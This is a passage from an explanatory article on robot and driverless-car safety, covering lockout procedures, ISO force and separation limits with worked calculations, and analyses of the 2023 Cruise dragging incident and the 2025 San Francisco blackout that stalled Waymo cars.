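| Normal production | Automatic mode, gate shut | Nothing |
| Teaching | Manual mode, at most 250 mm per second | Hold the enabling switch in the middle position |
| Repair | No power and no stored energy | Fit a personal padlock to each energy supply |
| Restart | Gate shut, nobody inside | Check the cell, then reset and start from outside |

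An enabling switch protects only the person holding it. That technician may not see a colleague on the far side of the arm, so each person inside should have their own switch. Workers also need a way to free someone the robot has pinned. Both parts of ISO 10218 provide for moving the arm without drive power, because switching the motors back on could worsen the injury.

### Lockout before maintenance

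Before making repairs, the technician should normally cut off all energy to the machine. OSHA's lockout rule, a federal regulation unlike R15.06, sets out the procedure. Workers shut the machine down, disconnect each energy source and padlock the switch or valve. They then release or restrain any stored energy, for instance by draining compressed air or supporting a raised arm that could fall. Before starting work, they check that the machine is de-energized, typically by trying to start it.

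Each worker fits their own padlock to the power switch and normally keeps the only key. If four people go in, the switch has four locks, and the machine stays off until the last person has come out. At one plant where nobody had locked off the power, a robot injected an employee's arm with grease.

The same omission led to a death at Ajin USA, a car-parts factory in Cusseta, Alabama, where an assembly line stopped on 18 June 2016. Regina Elsea, who was 20 and due to marry in two weeks, went into a robotic station with three colleagues to clear a sensor fault. According to OSHA, the robot restarted abruptly and fatally crushed her.

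OSHA found that the company had let employees enter robot cells without shutting off and securing the energy supplies, and had failed to provide safety locks. Padlocks on the energy supplies would have prevented the restart, whatever caused it. In 2020 the company pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over her death. The court imposed a $500,000 fine, $1 million in restitution and three years' probation. In the Tempe case, by contrast, only the safety driver was convicted.

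### Deaths and injuries

Elsea's death fits the wider pattern. In a study published in 2023, Larry Layne, a researcher at the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, searched the national census of fatal work injuries and found 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017, or about 1.6 a year. Stationary robots were involved in 83% of the deaths. In 78% of the deaths, the robot struck the worker while moving under its own power, often during maintenance.

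In a 2024 paper, Nathan Sanders, Elif Şener and Karen Chen identified 77 robot-related accidents between 2015 and 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers must send to OSHA.

| Type of robot | Accidents | Injuries | Most common injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | 54 | 66 | Finger amputations, fractures of the head and torso |
| Mobile | 23 | 27 | Fractures of the legs and feet |

These counts are probably too low. Both studies could count an injury only if the written record identified the machine as a robot, and some records may have used only the word "machine" or "conveyor". OSHA's reports cover only injuries that led to a hospital stay, an amputation or the loss of an eye, and they leave out many workplaces in states that run their own safety programmes. Neither study can show how dangerous robots are per hour of work, because nobody recorded how long people spent near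 them.

The figures also can't show whether the new standard works, since both periods ended before 2025. According to ANSI, more than 4.2 million industrial robots had been deployed worldwide by 2023, all before the standard. Any effect will appear slowly as factories replace those robots.

Still, the records of deaths help show when people get hurt. According to OSHA's guidance, many robot accidents happen outside normal operation, during programming, maintenance, testing, setup or adjustment. Requiring somebody to watch a fenced robot all day would prevent few of these accidents. Employers would probably prevent more by making the fenced area easier to enter safely and the robot harder to restart while someone is inside.

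### Why people bypass guards

In 2006 the federation of German accident insurers estimated from a survey of metalworking firms that workers there bypassed more than a third of the protective devices on their machines at least some of the time. The survey covered machine tools in general, so the figure for robot cells may differ, but the motives for bypassing the devices are likely to be similar.

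Workers sometimes bypass guards to save time. Suppose a robot jams 12 times in an eight-hour shift and each full lockout takes six minutes, for a total of 72 minutes. A worker who slips a spare actuator into the gate switch and frees the part in one minute each time saves an hour, and probably nothing bad will happen that day. A supervisor who needs the output may ignore the bypass. Workers have a better reason to bypass a guard when they can't see why a part keeps slipping unless the machine is moving, and the designer provided no safe mode for watching it up close.

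Under ISO 14119, the standard for interlocks, designers should consider why somebody might want to defeat a switch and remove the reason if they can. They can also hide the switch, fix it with screws that ordinary tools won't undo, or use a coded actuator so that a spare actuator or a magnet won't work the switch. They can program the controller to detect suspicious patterns, such as a gate that apparently never opens during a shift with several jams. The EU added the latest European edition of ISO 14119 to its list on the same day as the robot standard, according to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026).

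Making gate switches harder to bypass may not be enough on its own, because workers may instead climb the fence or ask a colleague to hold down a button. It is usually better to find out why the parts jam, or to move the sensors so that people can adjust them from outside.

In the United States, OSHA exempts minor adjustments from full lockout if they are routine, repetitive and integral to production, and if the employer provides other effective protection. A locked gate whose key the worker takes inside might qualify as that protection. The exemption makes sense for a jam that happens every hour, but a manager under pressure could stretch "routine" to cover almost any stoppage. Employers can reduce that risk by listing the permitted tasks in advance and requiring lockout for everything else, including undiagnosed faults. They also have to allow time for lockout when they set production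 targets, or workers will still have a reason to skip it.

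## How robots that share a workspace limit distance, speed and force

Some jobs are hard to do with a fence between the worker and the robot. If a robot arm holds a gearbox while a worker fits the seals, both have to be at the same bench, and locking out the power before every seal would take longer than the work itself. In 2016 ISO published a technical specification for such jobs, ISO/TS 15066. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares it with the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 and finds that the new standard incorporates the specification, so integrators no longer have to combine two documents.

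The standard now describes three methods. In hand guiding, a person steers the arm by holding it. In speed and separation monitoring, the robot must stop before anyone can touch it. In power and force limiting, the moving arm may touch a person, but the contact must stay within set limits. The 2016 text also listed a fourth method, keeping the arm still while someone is in the workspace, which is also used in fenced cells.

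### Why the robot itself is not "collaborative"

Manufacturers sell light arms with rounded edges and contact sensors as "collaborative robots", or cobots. ISO 10218-2 avoids the term because "collaborative" describes the application, not the robot, according to the introduction to BSI's edition. The maker of an arm can't know, for example, whether a customer will mount it where it could pin someone's hand against a steel fixture. In *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) warn that companies may neglect other protection because they believe a cobot is safe by design.

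The standard also assumes that everyone near the robot is a working adult, so an arm that meets its limits may still be unsafe in a shop, where a child might reach for it.

### Hand guiding

A worker might use hand guiding to lower a heavy windscreen into a car. The motors carry the weight while the worker moves the arm by a handle near the tool. The arm moves only while the worker holds an enabling switch. As in a fenced cell, the switch protects only the person holding it, so anyone else in the area needs separate protection.

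### Stopping before contact

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors such as laser scanners or overhead cameras measure how far away people are. If anyone comes closer than the protective separation distance, the robot must stop. The distance has to cover everything that moves between the moment a person comes too close and the moment the arm is still:

$$S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C$$

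Here v<sub>h</sub> is the person's speed towards the robot and v<sub>r</sub> the robot's speed towards the person. The system takes time t<sub>r</sub> to react, and the robot then takes time t<sub>s</sub> and distance d<sub>s</sub> to stop. C allows for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot, and for how far a hand can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.

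Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards an arm that is moving towards them at 1.0 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, the arm then travels 0.15 metres in the 0.3 seconds it takes to stop, and the allowances come to 0.3 metres.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel until the robot is still | 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| Robot's travel before it brakes | 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
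| Robot's stopping distance | | 0.15 |
| Measurement allowances | | 0.30 |
| Protective separation distance | | 1.19 |

The person's walking accounts for more than half of the total distance. A slower robot stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to walk into it. With the same braking, halving the robot's speed reduces the distance to 0.79 metres, and doubling it increases the distance to 2.22 metres. Engineers can therefore make the arm slow down in steps as someone approaches and stop only if the person comes very close.

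When a person walks away, the robot arm may restart by itself, whereas a robot behind a gate needs someone to reset it. Restarting automatically saves time, but the sensors have to detect everyone in the area, including somebody crouching behind a pallet.

The calculation also assumes that people walk. If somebody runs at 3 metres per second, the required distance is 1.75 metres, so a robot set up for 1.19 metres could still be moving when they reach it. The EU's tests for driverless cars make a similar assumption about pedestrians. The assumption is easier to defend in a factory, because an employer can forbid running.

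### From a force limit to a speed limit

Power and force limiting has become much more important in practice in recent years, according to IBF Solutions. It allows two kinds of contact. In a free impact (the standard's "transient contact"), the arm hits a hand that can recoil. In clamping ("quasi-static contact"), the arm traps the hand against something solid. Free-impact limits are twice the clamping limits, except on the skull, forehead and face, where the two are equal.

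An engineer can't program a pain limit directly, so ISO/TS 15066 converts it into a speed. It treats the robot and the body part as two masses with a spring between them, which represents the skin and flesh. The spring compresses until both masses are moving at the same speed, and the force is greatest at that moment. By then the spring has stored energy equal to ½μv², where v is the robot's speed before contact and

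$$\mu = \frac{1}{1/m_{\text{person}} + 1/m_{\text{robot}}}$$

A spring of stiffness k that pushes back with force F stores F²/(2k). Setting the two energies equal gives the highest permitted speed:

$$v = \frac{F}{\sqrt{k\mu}}$$

ISO/TS 15066 was based on the assumption that the robot and the person stay together after they collide. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because the force peaks before the two could bounce apart.

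The robot's effective mass is usually half the mass of its moving parts plus the full mass of its tool and load. An arm with 16 kg of moving parts and a 2 kg gripper therefore has an effective mass of 10 kg. The other values below come from ISO/TS 15066, as reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

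| | Hand | Chest |
|---|---|---|
| Force limit, free impact | 280 N | 280 N |
| Stiffness | 75 N/mm | 25 N/mm |
| Effective mass of the body part | 0.6 kg | 40 kg |
| μ with a 10 kg robot | 0.57 kg | 8 kg |
| Highest speed, free impact | 1.4 m/s | 0.6 m/s |

A robot arm is allowed to hit a person's hand more than twice as fast as the chest, even though the hand is stiffer. This is because the hand is so light that the arm pushes it away before much energy goes into the flesh, while the chest hardly moves.

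In this model, the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after the arm touches the hand and 28 milliseconds after it touches the chest. Early force-limiting methods detected contact from changes in motor current and then stopped the arm, according to *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (2024). Stopping after contact helps to prevent clamping, but an arm can't slow down much in 4 milliseconds, so it has to be moving slowly enough before it touches anyone.

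### When the hand has nowhere to go

If the arm traps the hand against a fixture, the hand can't recoil. The calculation therefore treats the hand's mass as infinite, and μ becomes the robot's full 10 kg. With the clamping limit of 140 newtons, the permitted speed falls to 0.16 metres per second.

Zanella and colleagues point out that ISO/TS 15066 halved the force limit for clamping but left the body part's mass unchanged, which gives a speed limit about four times too high for a trapped hand. They found that the error is largest for the neck, hands and arms.

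The specification was also unclear about which contacts count as clamping. Many arms now back away as soon as they detect a collision, so they may trap a hand for only a fraction of a second. Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022) found that one definition in ISO/TS 15066 depends on whether the body part can recoil, while another also depends on how long the contact lasts. A guide published by the TÜV Austria Group counts contacts of up to half a second as free impacts if the person can then pull away. When a 10 kg arm briefly traps a hand, treating the contact as clamping gives very different results from treating it as a free impact.

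| How the integrator treats the contact | Force limit | Mass of the hand | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a free impact, because it is short | 280 N | 0.6 kg | 1.36 m/s |
| As clamping, with the tabulated mass | 140 N | 0.6 kg | 0.68 m/s |
| As clamping, with a hand that can't move | 140 N | Infinite | 0.16 m/s |

By the same formula, an arm moving at 1.36 metres per second would press an immobile hand with nearly 1,200 newtons, so an integrator could follow one published reading of the specification and still break someone's fingers.

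The 2025 standard reduces this danger by requiring integrators to measure the forces and pressures of contact. They drive the robot into a device whose spring and padding imitate a body part, and compare the reading with the limit. But integrators have to choose where to measure, which Hartmann and colleagues note takes experience. They suggest that simulation could find the worst points before any measurement. The limits are in an informative annex, which is formally only guidance, whereas the annex with the separation distance is binding.

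The robot's mass is uncertain too. Kirschner and colleagues wanted to test four commercial arms, but they found reliable manufacturer figures for the masses of the moving parts for only one. The half-mass rule usually overestimates the effective mass, which makes the robot slower than necessary, but in some positions the rule underestimates it. Engineers can calculate the effective mass more exactly from the joint angles, but they also need to know the direction of contact.

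### The people who felt the pain

Much of the data behind the limits comes from the University of Mainz in Germany. Researchers there pressed slowly on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults and recorded the force and pressure at which each person began to feel pain. ISO also used earlier recommendations from German accident insurers, which aimed to keep the risk of minor injury low. Neither source covered sudden impacts, so the doubled limits for free impact are based on separate research.

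Later experiments have tested impacts directly. Han, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, swung a 13 kg pendulum into the upper arms and thighs of 37 men. They raised the speed in small steps from 0.8 metres per second until the man reported pain or the speed reached 2 metres per second. They tested each man with both a rounded surface and a wedge with a 5 mm edge radius. The table gives the 75th percentile of the forces at which pain began, along with results from a 2022 German study by Roland Behrens and colleagues, who strapped the body part in place and used a smaller contact surface.

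| | ISO/TS 15066 limit | Han, rounded surface | Han, wedge | Behrens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 300 N | 272 N | 168 N | 115 N |
| Thigh | 440 N | 311 N | 255 N | 204 N |

Every measured value is below the limit, perhaps partly because ISO drew on research into injury as well as pain, as Han and colleagues point out. But the results suggest that a single force limit for each body part is too crude, because the same arm hurt at a much lower force when the surface was sharper.

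The men were between 19 and 32. The researchers excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure, asthma or disorders of the muscles and joints, and included no women because too few applied. They did not test the hand because its bones might break, although it is one of the body parts most likely to be near a robot's gripper. Two earlier Korean trials also tested only men. *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2019) had 90 volunteers, and *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* had 40. A 2003 study by Linda Chesterton and colleagues found that women on average feel pain at lower pressures than men. None of the three trials shows what contact with a robot arm at the limit would feel like to a 60-year-old female worker with arthritis.

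### Pain as a moral limit

According to Han and colleagues, ISO/TS 15066 sets its pain threshold at the 75th percentile of the measured thresholds. Three-quarters of the people in such a sample begin to feel pain at or below that value, so contact within the limit can still hurt.

A stricter limit need not slow the robot much. In the Korean trial, the 25th percentile of the pain threshold for the wedge on the upper arm was 122 newtons, and the 75th was 168. Permitted speed is proportional to force, so using the lower figure would slow the robot arm by a little over a quarter, and at the limit three in four of the volunteers would feel no pain instead of one in four. The committee had to decide whose pain to disregard, and stating the limit as a percentile makes that decision look more technical than it is.

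Pain is still a sensible basis for the limits. Researchers can ethically press on a volunteer until it hurts, but not until it causes an injury. Injury data come mostly from corpses, crash-test dummies and reconstructed accidents, which reveal little about bruises. Pain also usually starts before injury, an assumption that Park and colleagues state explicitly. In the pendulum trial, two collisions reddened the skin and none caused a bruise. The assumption is less reliable for people who bruise easily or whose illness has dulled the feeling in their hands, many of whom the trial excluded.

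Others think the limit is too strict because it can make robots too slow to be useful, and researchers have begun to study how much pain people can bear. In the trial with 40 men, the average force at which pain began ranged from 24 to 107 newtons, depending on the body part. The most force they could bear ranged from 90 to 430 newtons, about four times as much. A limit based on bearable pain might therefore allow robots to move about four times as fast.

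That would be hard to justify. The men in the pendulum trial had agreed to be hit, had insurance and could end the test by saying that it hurt. A worker would have to accept the pain as part of the job, while most of the benefit of a faster robot would go to the employer. Even the present limits suit occasional accidents better than daily contact. An arm that brushes somebody's wrist 50 times a shift could stay within them each time, and Zanella and colleagues note that the standards barely cover sustained or repeated loading.

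### A sharp tool on a safe arm

A force limit protects people only if the force spreads over enough skin, so the standard also limits pressure, which matters most for edges and tools. If the pressure limit for a clamped hand were 200 newtons per square centimetre (a round figure for illustration), a screwdriver held by the arm and touching 0.05 square centimetres of skin would reach it at 10 newtons, one-fourteenth of the force limit. An arm set to stop at 100 newtons could therefore drive the screwdriver into the hand without registering a collision.

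Slowing down is impractical because the formula would limit the 10 kg arm to about 1 centimetre per second. The formula also stops applying once the tip pierces the skin, because pierced skin no longer behaves like a spring. Even a Class I robot, which can press with at most 50 newtons, would produce 1,000 newtons per square centimetre through that tip. Zanella and colleagues associate pressures above that level with needles.

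Under ISO/TS 15066, sharp contact should not happen. An integrator can round or pad the edges, cover the tool's tip until it meets the screw, or use separation monitoring so that the arm stops before anyone can reach the tool. Doubling the contact area also doubles the speed that the pressure limit allows, until the force limit becomes the stricter of the two.

### What slower motion costs

Suppose the 10 kg arm carries a part one metre, returns for the next and spends four seconds of each cycle gripping and placing. The table ignores the time the arm needs to speed up and slow down.

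| Worst contact the integrator has to assume | Speed | Parts per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None, because the robot is behind a fence | 1.5 m/s | 675 |
| Free impact with the chest | 0.63 m/s | 500 |
| Clamped hand | 0.16 m/s | 220 |
| Clamped face | 0.075 m/s | 117 |

If the controller can't determine which part of the body the robot might hit, the integrator has to assume the worst case, which is often a blow to the face. Zanella and colleagues calculated that this assumption would limit a light robot arm made by Franka Emika to 0.10 metres per second. The arm could move more than ten times as fast if its controller had exact information about its effective mass and could reliably determine that the robot would hit only a person's arm or torso, with nothing behind the person.

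Changing the layout may be the cheapest improvement. If the integrator moves the fixture so that the arm can't trap a hand or reach anyone's head, the worst remaining contact is with the chest, and output in this example rises from 117 parts an hour to 500.

Most force-limiting systems keep the robot slow even when nobody is near it, but some researchers have proposed switching between separation monitoring and force limiting depending on how close people are. If a worker spends ten minutes an hour close enough to the arm to get a hand trapped, the robot could run at full speed for the other fifty and make about 600 parts in that time. The company would need to buy sensors reliable enough to protect people, and many small firms prefer a simpler system.

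Researchers are also trying to make the arm hit people less hard. Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi designed a controller, tested in simulation, that makes a robot respond to a push as if it were lighter, which would permit higher speeds under the formula. It may work less well in a hard collision, because the motors have to act before the force peaks, which took 29 to 41 milliseconds in the pendulum trial. Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023), in *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, instead give the controller an energy budget and restrict its commands when the budget runs low. For a clamped hand, the budget would be about 0.13 joules, roughly what an apple gains falling 13 centimetres. Zanella and colleagues object that this approach treats every contact as clamping, so it slows the robot even where people have room to recoil.

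Hartmann and colleagues expect the new measurement requirements to make even simple applications more expensive to engineer, which may discourage companies from having people and robots share a workspace when the job doesn't require it. For fast work, they think separation monitoring or a traditional fence will often remain the better choice.

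## Road situations that written rules handle badly

Engineers cannot rearrange a city for a driverless car the way a factory integrator can move a fixture when a robot arm could trap a hand, so they write rules for the situations they expect. Most drivers would agree that a car should pull out of traffic after a minor collision, but in San Francisco in 2023, a robotaxi did so with an injured woman underneath it. Most would also agree that a car should treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop. In 2025, robotaxis designed to do this stood still at intersections with dead lights for minutes at a time.

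### A collision the car misread

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, pulled away from a green light in downtown San Francisco beside a human-driven Nissan. A woman was crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the robotaxi.

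Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find out what its car had done, and published the findings with parts blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Times in the table start from the moment the robotaxi touched the pedestrian.

| Seconds | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hit the woman at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She landed in the robotaxi's lane, when the car was about 6.6 metres from the point where it hit her |
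| −0.25 | The robotaxi began to brake and steer, at 19 mph |
| 0 | It hit her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel ran over her |
| 1.78 | It stopped |
| 1.83 | It set off again to pull over, with her underneath |
| 5.8 | A mismatch in wheel speeds triggered a fault response, which stopped the car |
| 8.8 | It came to rest after dragging her about 6 metres |

After a collision, Cruise's software could make an emergency stop and stay there, or pull over into the outermost lane. It chose partly by the type of object involved and which side of the car the object had hit. Pulling over makes sense when another car has clipped a door, because a car stopped in traffic may cause a second crash.

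The software chose to pull over because it got the woman's position wrong. It located the impact from the object's last tracked position, but she was so low and close that the lidar sensors registered only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so it recorded a side collision. Its failure to recognise her did not affect the choice, because it treated everything except motor vehicles as a possible person. The car had no need to move because it was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong.

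The software had misidentified the collision and correctly applied its rule to the wrong one. Ranking people above traffic flow would not have helped, because the software would still have wrongly located the woman beside the car. A human driver would not have needed to know exactly what had happened. According to Exponent, an alert driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

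In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) points out that the Cruise car stayed still for only about a twentieth of a second. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that it should have waited for them, and suggests that Cruise may have designed it to move quickly because the public had criticized its cars for blocking traffic. The car might have dragged the pedestrian up to 100 feet (30 metres) if its fault response had not stopped it.

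It is less clear whether the car could have avoided hitting her at all. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver probably could not have. It also suggested that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted when the Nissan hit her. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her completely, because the Nissan hit her two seconds before that point. The software had checked whether the woman or the Nissan would enter the robotaxi's path, but not whether they would hit each other.

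### A rule that worked until hundreds of cars needed it

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At a dark traffic light, a Waymo car is supposed to stop, take its turn and go. Sometimes it first asks a remote assistant for confirmation and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

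Waymo (2026) gave a fuller account to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi passenger services. Signals began to fail at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable trouble. At about 5 p.m. confirmation requests rose well above normal, the assistants fell behind, and some cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

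Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. After over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and after the rest, somebody had to retrieve it. Waymo says some of the stops had other causes, such as congestion.

Asking for confirmation costs very little when one car does it. The cost rises quickly once requests arrive faster than assistants can answer them. If λ requests arrive each minute and the assistants can answer μ, then after t minutes a car joining the queue waits

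$$W = t\left(\frac{\lambda}{\mu} - 1\right)$$

If requests exceed capacity by only a tenth, a car that requests help after 55 minutes, roughly the time between the surge and the suspension, waits five and a half minutes. If requests arrive at twice the rate that assistants can handle, it waits 55 minutes. Waiting cars also block intersections, which may create more situations in which other cars need help. The 7,000 successful crossings are good evidence that one car can cross a dark intersection, but they could not have revealed this problem.

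San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. Emergency dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline and spent most of the time on hold, including during one 53-minute call. An ambulance arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo stopped it on the way. At the burning substation, firefighters had to move a Waymo to let other crews through. The city accepts that its records are incomplete and that it can't fully separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

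At a CPUC conference on 9 January, Waymo's representative acknowledged that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". Citing trade secrets, he declined to say how many cars had stalled, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo released the count three weeks later but told the commission that the event raised no safety or reliability issue for the new rules to address.

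San Francisco disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans that scale with the size of a company's fleet, along with joint exercises to test them. Scaling the plans is sensible because a test of one car cannot show what happens when hundreds request help. According to the California DMV, its April 2026 rules also let it limit the size of a company's fleet when safety requires it.

### Gestures and emergency scenes

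A raised hand can mean "stop", "go ahead" or "thank you", and it may be meant for somebody else. Video from the Cruise car shows the woman waving or signalling, possibly at the oncoming traffic, just before the Nissan hit her. A car that took every wave as permission to proceed would sometimes drive at a person who was greeting a friend, while one that ignored every wave would keep waiting at a crosswalk for a pedestrian who had waved it through. Engineers have good reason to prefer waiting because it is safer, but the pedestrian may give up and step out just as the car begins to move.

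A driverless car that waits a long time at an emergency scene can also be dangerous. San Francisco's firefighters follow a series of steps to move one, and each step takes somebody away from the emergency. They first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they speak to the company through the car's microphone and speaker. If the company can't move the car remotely, it may release control so that a firefighter can drive the car away.

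During the power cut, the city sent a crew to a fire near Grant Avenue at 5:32 p.m. and messaged the robotaxi companies to avoid the area. The first crew arrived at 5:36, and the city repeated the message a minute later. A Waymo then blocked another crew on Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 to have the car removed and was still on hold at 5:53.

The UN's draft guidance calls people with authority to direct traffic "road safety agents". Under Britain's proposal, an automated driving system (ADS) must have strategies for detecting and responding to their instructions, such as to pull over, give way, avoid a road or stay at the scene of a collision. GlobalAutoRegs lists lights, sirens, audio messages and written signs among the ways an agent may give these instructions, but its summary doesn't mention hand signals, which San Francisco's firefighters try first. Having remote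 staff interpret the instructions is a reasonable fallback when one car can't, but on 20 December those staff were already overloaded.

The UN requirement not to disrupt traffic unreasonably sets no limit on how long a car may wait for advice at a traffic light that is out. Britain's revised explanation of the requirement, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), gives only routine examples. The limit surely falls between ten seconds and ten minutes, but it depends on what is behind the car, and even one minute may be too long if that is an ambulance.

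The requirement can also conflict with caution. According to NHTSA's record of the Cruise recall, the company designed its cars' response to a collision to minimise both safety risks and "other disruption". On the night of the collision, the car pulled over, which served the second purpose, but it should have stayed where it was.

California's 2026 rules avoid some of these problems by letting emergency officials instruct the company directly. Officials can declare an electronic exclusion zone, or geofence. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and no more of its cars may enter. If its cars violate the zone, the DMV can restrict or suspend its permit. The rules also require companies to answer emergency calls within 30 seconds, so the long waits on Waymo's hotline would have been violations.

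These duties are clear and easy to check, but narrow. The 30-second limit applies to answering the call, not to moving the car. In the ambulance case, the city asked Waymo to move the car at 5:28 p.m. and was still asking when help would arrive at 5:55. The two-minute limit applies to sending the instruction, and a stuck car can't follow it. An official also needs time to declare a zone, so the first firefighter at a crash will still have to use gestures.

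### Why nobody can fully define "careful"

Adding definitions solves only part of the problem. In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann used the term "open texture" to describe how a definition that works in familiar cases can leave an unexpected one undecided. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park clearly forbids a car, but it doesn't settle whether a child may ride an electric toy car there. Lawmakers can add a case to the rule only after somebody has thought of it.

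Hart noted that legal systems often deal with this by using a broad standard, such as "due care", and letting courts apply it to each case. California's crosswalk law, for example, requires a driver approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to "exercise all due care" and to slow down or take other action "as necessary" to protect that person. As the woman crossed the Cruise car's lane, the car sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because its software correctly predicted that she would leave the lane before it arrived.

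Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with the law. A lawyer for Cruise could reply that slowing down was not "necessary", since the pedestrian left the lane in time. More data would not resolve this, because both sides accept the same speeds and positions. Koopman has the better argument on safety, since accelerating towards somebody leaves less time to react if something unexpected happens. But an engineer who wants to program "due care" has to choose how certain a prediction must be before the car may speed up, and the law doesn't specify a threshold.

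Human drivers have to interpret the same words, and they often do it badly, but they can do it with the situation in front of them. Engineers have to settle much of the interpretation months earlier.

Vague standards are still useful for judging conduct afterwards, including conduct that nobody foresaw. A list of forbidden manoeuvres written in 2022 might well have omitted driving off with a pedestrian under the car, but a requirement to drive carefully would cover it. Such standards are much less help to someone who has to write the software.

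### What a patch fixes

Developers can reply that they learn from each failure and correct it with a software update that reaches every car, whereas other drivers learn very little from one person's mistake. This argument is strong when a situation recurs often but weaker when it is rare, because an update may prevent a repeat of the last incident without fixing the weakness behind it.

Cruise had already issued such a fix. In March 2023 one of its cars ran into the back of an articulated bus after its software mispredicted how the bus would move. Cruise updated the software two days later and concluded, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*, that the scenario "would not recur". That may have been correct, but the fix was irrelevant to the dragging six months later.

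At least three changes would probably have kept the car still after it first stopped that night.

| Change | Where it would help |
|---|---|
| Correct the lane edge on the map | On that stretch of street |
| Locate impacts more accurately | Where a person is low and close to the car |
| Wait for a human after any collision that may involve a person | Even where the car has misread the collision |

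With any one of these changes, the car would pass a simulated replay of the crash, so Cruise could not use a replay to tell whether a patch is narrow or broad. The recall that followed covered 950 vehicles. In a description of the defect quoted by NHTSA, Cruise gives the example of a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. A company can more easily show that it has fixed a defect when it describes the defect narrowly.

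Waiting for a human is the broadest of the three changes, but the power cut showed what can happen when many cars wait at once. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that driverless cars generally stop when they are unsure. On an ordinary day, a company can follow both lessons, because collisions with people are rare and it can keep some assistants free for them. After an earthquake, requests about collisions might arrive at the same time as requests from cars that are unsure what to do.

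Waymo has since added an alarm for sudden increases in requests about dead signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that its cars ask for confirmation less often. This should shorten the queue, but it removes a check that Waymo introduced out of caution. Neither of the company's accounts gives the number of times an assistant had told a car not to go, a figure needed to judge the added risk.

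Both changes are designed for power cuts, but an earthquake could also block roads and cut the mobile connection to the assistants. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argues that regulators should require proof that Waymo's cars could handle an earthquake. His demand is reasonable, because Waymo says its confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages, and that evidence did not carry over to a larger one. The hotline had also failed before the outage. On 8 June 2025, city dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls to it without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text.

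A better test of a patch uses situations its designers have not seen. For the Cruise crash, an assessor could replace the woman with a child or a fallen cyclist, move the impact to a rear wheel and put a different error in the map. The European Commission has proposed guidance for judging whether tests cover enough of the operating environment, driving skills, scenario types and traffic rules, and how these interact. The Commission accepts that covering any one of them is not sufficient. The list does not include the number of cars that face the same problem at once, so a company could cover all four thoroughly and still miss a failure like the one in the power cut.

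Past failures can also help to estimate how many kinds remain unseen. The mathematician I. J. Good published a method in 1953 that he credited to Alan Turing. If a fleet has recorded N failures, and n<sub>1</sub> of them are of a kind that has occurred only once, the chance that the next failure is of a new kind is roughly

$$P(\text{new kind}) \approx \frac{n_1}{N}$$

Suppose a company has recorded 500 failures, 60 of which were the only one of their kind. About 12% of its future failures would be of kinds it had not recorded. If it patched every known kind perfectly and introduced no new faults, its failure rate would fall by about 88%, though the remaining 12% could include the most serious failures. The estimate assumes that conditions stay much the same, so it would be unreliable after the company moved to a new city or tripled its fleet.

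The result also depends on how analysts categorize the failures. An analyst could file the Cruise crash under "pedestrian low on the ground", where it might be the only example, or under "car moved without identifying what it had hit", where it might be one of several. Broader categories leave fewer unique failures and make the software look closer to complete. Regulators would therefore need the full incident records as well as the company's totals.

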